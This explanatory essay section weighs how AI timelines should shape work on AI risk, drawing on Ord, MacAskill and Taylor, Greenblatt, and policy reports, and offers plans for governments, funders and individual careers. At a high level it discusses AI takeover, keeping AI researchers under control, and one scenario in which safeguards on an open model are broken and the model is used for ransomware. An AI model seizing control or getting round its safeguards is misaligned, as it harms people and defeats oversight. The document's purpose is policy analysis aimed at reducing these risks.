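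Slow projects can still be worthwhile. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise achieve ten or a hundred times as much. One of his examples of work that grew over many years is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told him he hoped to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, but he still meets people who took up the subject after reading it.

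These examples are all successes, and founders whose organisations failed early rarely write essays about them. That Ord had time in 2020 is also weak evidence about whether an author has time now. A tenfold advantage is probably rare, but the test usually requires a much smaller one. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. That guess is reasonable if people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

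### Which future is worth saving most?

The test doesn't account for whether success would matter more in some futures than in others. MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

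| Automated by the end of | Who probably leads | What the world is like | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Much as it is now, with no binding international agreements on AI | Probably very fast progress, driven by software |
| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, possibly China | Accustomed to AI at today's level or higher | Probably slower progress |
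| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI is part of most of the economy, and safety researchers have had 20 more years | Probably slower still |

They then distinguish work to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, from work to improve the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover and *V* the average value of the future without one, on a scale where a nearly ideal future counts as 1. The expected value is about *P* × *V*. Cutting takeover risk by a small amount Δ*P* adds Δ*P* × *V*, and improving the future by Δ*V* adds *P* × Δ*V*. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more when the future without one is likely to go well, and improving that future is worth more when a takeover is less likely.

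To estimate *V*, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities for each date. The table shows Taylor's guesses. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on everything higher in the table having gone well.

| What has to go well | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all the world's resources | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage | 97% | 96% | 95% |
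| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and can trade with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% |

Multiplying Taylor's four numbers gives 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27 for 2035. In her view, then, avoiding a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario (0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29). MacAskill is much more pessimistic about both scenarios, at 0.044 and 0.068, but his figure is also higher for 2035, by a ratio of 1.54. The published figure for Taylor's 2045 scenario is 0.14, although her four numbers multiply to about 0.16. Using the product instead reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't affect the comparison between 2035 and 2027.

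Taylor partly explains her first number. In the 2027 scenario, she gives China a 10% chance of a decisive lead and the United States 85%. She puts the risk that a tiny group takes control at about 50% if China leads and 22% if the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. By 2035, the risk if the United States leads falls to 10% because slower progress makes a coup harder, but China's chance of leading rises to 30%. By 2045, China's chance reaches 50%, which is a large part of the reason for that scenario's lower rating.

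The first two rows account for very little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. On those rows alone, the 2035 scenario is only 4% better by Taylor's numbers and 6% better by MacAskill's. The rest comes from guesses about whether people in power will have good values and think well. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unsure about his number for thinking well.

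They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They initially expected longer timelines to be better but changed their minds after thinking about China. They think the main lesson is that people should consider both how much they can lower the risk of a takeover and how good the future would be if one is avoided. The calculation supports that lesson, but it is weak evidence about which year matters most.

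### Different advice for researchers and funders

By these figures, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. This assumes she considers the two scenarios equally likely, because Forethought's note doesn't account for how likely each one is. If she thinks the 2035 scenario is four times as likely, the threshold rises to between five and six points.

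MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well may be right to focus on short timelines. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, newcomers will have little time to learn, so the people who can help will mostly be those who can start immediately. Experienced people also tend to have good access to the leading companies, and they could lose that advantage if a government project or a Chinese company took the lead.

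Funders should look further ahead, to scenarios closer to 2035. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within a year, because new organisations have to hire and train staff. If progress is slow enough, AI systems that do research about as well as humans could work under reliable control for some years, and a funder could then use thousands of copies without recruiting or training each one.

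Resources can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other donors would also have had more time to notice the problem, which might leave less for the movement to do.

For people trying to improve the future in other ways, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for scenarios in which AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely if AI takes longer, so more of this work would survive to have an effect. But later AI could also be less safe. Today's models learn first from human writing and so pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make them unusually safe, and AI that arrives in 2045 could be built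 by some other method.

### The case for concentrating on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord's essay that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. At 50%, Ord's five-year book would have to be worth twice as much as a quick project to justify the wait, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's forecast. That gap is small compared with the differences between projects, so their disagreement is mostly about leverage.

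Greenblatt thinks leverage is higher on short timelines because fewer people have prepared for them, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. He also thinks people reason better about concrete, near-term problems. Ord grants most of these advantages. The greater danger is a good reason to focus on short timelines only if effort can still reduce it. If takeover were 95% likely in some 2027 scenario and nothing could change that, work on that scenario would have no leverage.

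He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and long-term work to help less if AI comes soon. This difference can matter as much as the probability of each scenario. Suppose a quick project is worth 10 units if AI comes early, while a slow one is worth 1 if it comes early and 12 if it comes late. If the quick project is worthless in the late scenario, it is the better choice only when early arrival is at least 57% likely. If it is still worth 6 units in the late scenario, that threshold falls to 40%.

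How much of the value carries over depends on the work (section 7), and some work for short timelines could do harm. Another reader replied to Greenblatt that AI companies have used the same argument. They say that powerful AI could come soon, so careful people should be at the frontier, and then they advance the frontier themselves. A law written hastily for 2027 could also still be in force in 2035. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small but agrees that people should watch for them.

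The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the work should go towards making the future better, and that this work has more leverage if AI takes longer. MacAskill and Taylor argue roughly that. Greenblatt doesn't agree, but says he is very uncertain.

Ord and Greenblatt also differ over what people already do. Ord suspects that the AI safety community is betting on advanced AI arriving early, not just hedging against it. One of his readers thinks the opposite, at least outside technical safety, because almost no research on the other problems of advanced AI explains how anyone would solve them if it came soon. As section 7 noted, nobody has the data to settle this, but the best use of the next grant or researcher depends on the answer.

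### Plans for a government

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how far they depend on a timeline. Some are useful whenever AI arrives, some make sense only if certain evidence appears, and some take so long to build that work on them has to start before there is evidence. The table applies this sorting to a government, a funder and a person choosing a career.

| | Useful in every scenario | Wait for stated evidence | Slow, so start now |
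|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Staff who can test advanced models and track trends | Restrictions on a model that shows a dangerous ability | Unemployment insurance and retraining that can expand quickly |
| Funder | Independent testing and better forecasting | Large budgets for AI workers that do safety research | New research fields, including AI safety in China |
| Person | Skill in designing and judging experiments | A change of job if the main assumption behind it fails | A doctorate or a senior government career |

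Sarma and colleagues only partly accept the usual arguments for and against caution. Preparing too late could leave dangerous models without safeguards. Preparing too much does harm that is harder to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody begins. People can also defend almost any expense by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. Governments should therefore begin with measures that do reasonably well in many futures. A team that can test models for hacking ability is useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, and for more than one design of AI.

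Governments can check whether a measure is this robust by testing it against several futures. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for this purpose, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, each with two endings. They vary in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one group controls it or many do. The plateau already looks unlikely, since it has progress and investment slowing by late 2026. But in one of its endings, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available AI model, altered copies spread online, and hackers use them to overwhelm shops and town councils with ransomware. Better defences for small organisations would help in that future as well as in one with far more powerful AI.

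*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes a similar national strategy. The United States would aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, instead of either racing to build AGI or slowing it down. Part of the plan is to make the AI industry harder to disrupt, which would be useful on any timeline.

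Other projects make sense only on some timelines. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that Europe would have no reason to build its own advanced AI if transformative AI were two years away, but that building it could be the most important thing to do if transformative AI were ten years away. A European minister who thinks the two timelines are equally likely could begin with the parts of the project that take longest and have other uses, such as securing power connections and training engineers, and put off the most expensive commitments until she knows more.

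Governments can use evidence to decide when to act, but different policies need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do in tests, before anyone sells it, and would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments can start helping workers once job losses appear, provided that a way to pay for the help already exists. Setting that up takes years of legislation and administration, and if AI replaced many office workers at once, there might not be new jobs to retrain them for. Support for research and training should stay steady, because stopping and starting it with each new forecast wastes much of it.

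Good triggers are hard to write. Under one proposed trigger, planners should rethink longer timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Whether that has happened, by the Anthropic index described in section 4, depends on what "substantially automated" means. If AI only has to do large parts of each task, the trigger was met months ago. If AI has to lead the work, Anthropic was about halfway there in August 2026, and if AI has to work entirely alone, the trigger is still far away.

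Sarma and colleagues themselves advise against trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. A government could avoid much of this difficulty by having the trip wire start a review. For example, if two independent groups find that a model can carry out a month-long software project, a named agency might have 30 days to recommend whether to tighten testing, with draft rules already prepared. A yearly review would be too slow if powerful AI may arrive in the late 2020s.

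Slow measures lose value with each year a government delays them. If the hazard is constant and the median time to critical AI is *m* years, each year of delay cuts the chance of finishing in time by a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/*m*), however long the project takes. That is about 13% for a five-year median and 6% for a twelve-year one. A government with the longer timeline loses less by spending a year improving the plan, but it still has a reason not to wait until the next election to start.

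### Plans for a funder

A funder should consider what other donors already fund. Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year and should ideally put a third of it into early scenarios. If other donors already spend $500 million of their $900 million on those, a funder with the remaining $100 million should put all of it into later ones, even if she thinks early arrival is quite likely. Splitting her own money in the ideal proportions would leave the field as a whole further from that ideal. She would first need to know how others divide their spending, and a survey to find out might be one of her better first grants.

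MacAskill and Taylor give examples of grants whose value depends on when advanced AI arrives. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing methods are most valuable if it arrives soon. Teaching school pupils and university students about AI risk does little by the end of 2027 but could do a lot by 2035 or 2045. A donor who supports a candidate for a state legislature may help someone who reaches national office ten years later. Building up AI safety research in China takes a long time and matters more on longer timelines, because China is then more likely to lead.

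Investments raise the same problem. Shares in today's leading AI companies do best if timelines are short, but that is also when a funder would find it hardest to spend the gains in time. If AI takes longer, a slump could cut the value of the shares, or new companies could overtake today's leaders. A funder who means to spend most of her money in the 2030s should therefore keep a good part of it in other assets.

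Funders also need to estimate how likely a project is to finish too late. An advocate of research into human reproductive genetics reports that several funders said AGI would arrive too soon for such work to matter. If they think there is a 90% chance that AGI arrives first, the research, if completed in time, would have to be worth ten times as much as a quick project to justify a grant, but at 40% it would only have to be worth 1.7 times as much.

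### Choosing a career

One person can't spread a career across every timeline. Ord recommends that the field as a whole cover each plausible period while individuals specialise. Someone who can already improve the safety of next year's models should keep doing that, while someone with a rare chance to found an institution or rise to a senior post over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first.

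With a constant hazard and a twelve-year median, a post that takes ten years to reach has a 44% chance of coming too late. To pass the break-even test, it must offer about 1.8 times as much value as the best immediate job. With a five-year median, the chance of coming too late rises to 75%, and the post must offer four times as much. A civil servant with an unusual talent for negotiation might meet both thresholds, while a good programmer who finds meetings tedious would probably meet neither.

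A long career path, like a doctorate, is easier to justify if its early years achieve something. A junior official who works on AI rules while gaining experience will have done some good even if advanced AI arrives in the third year.

Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made a five-year project obsolete in its fourth year. The project may still have been the best choice given what they knew at the start. It is easier to overlook the opposite regret, that someone who spends ten years on one urgent six-month project after another may find in 2036 that transformative AI still hasn't arrived and nobody has trained the experts who are now needed. She can guard against this by deciding in advance when to review the evidence, perhaps once a year, and what would make her change course.
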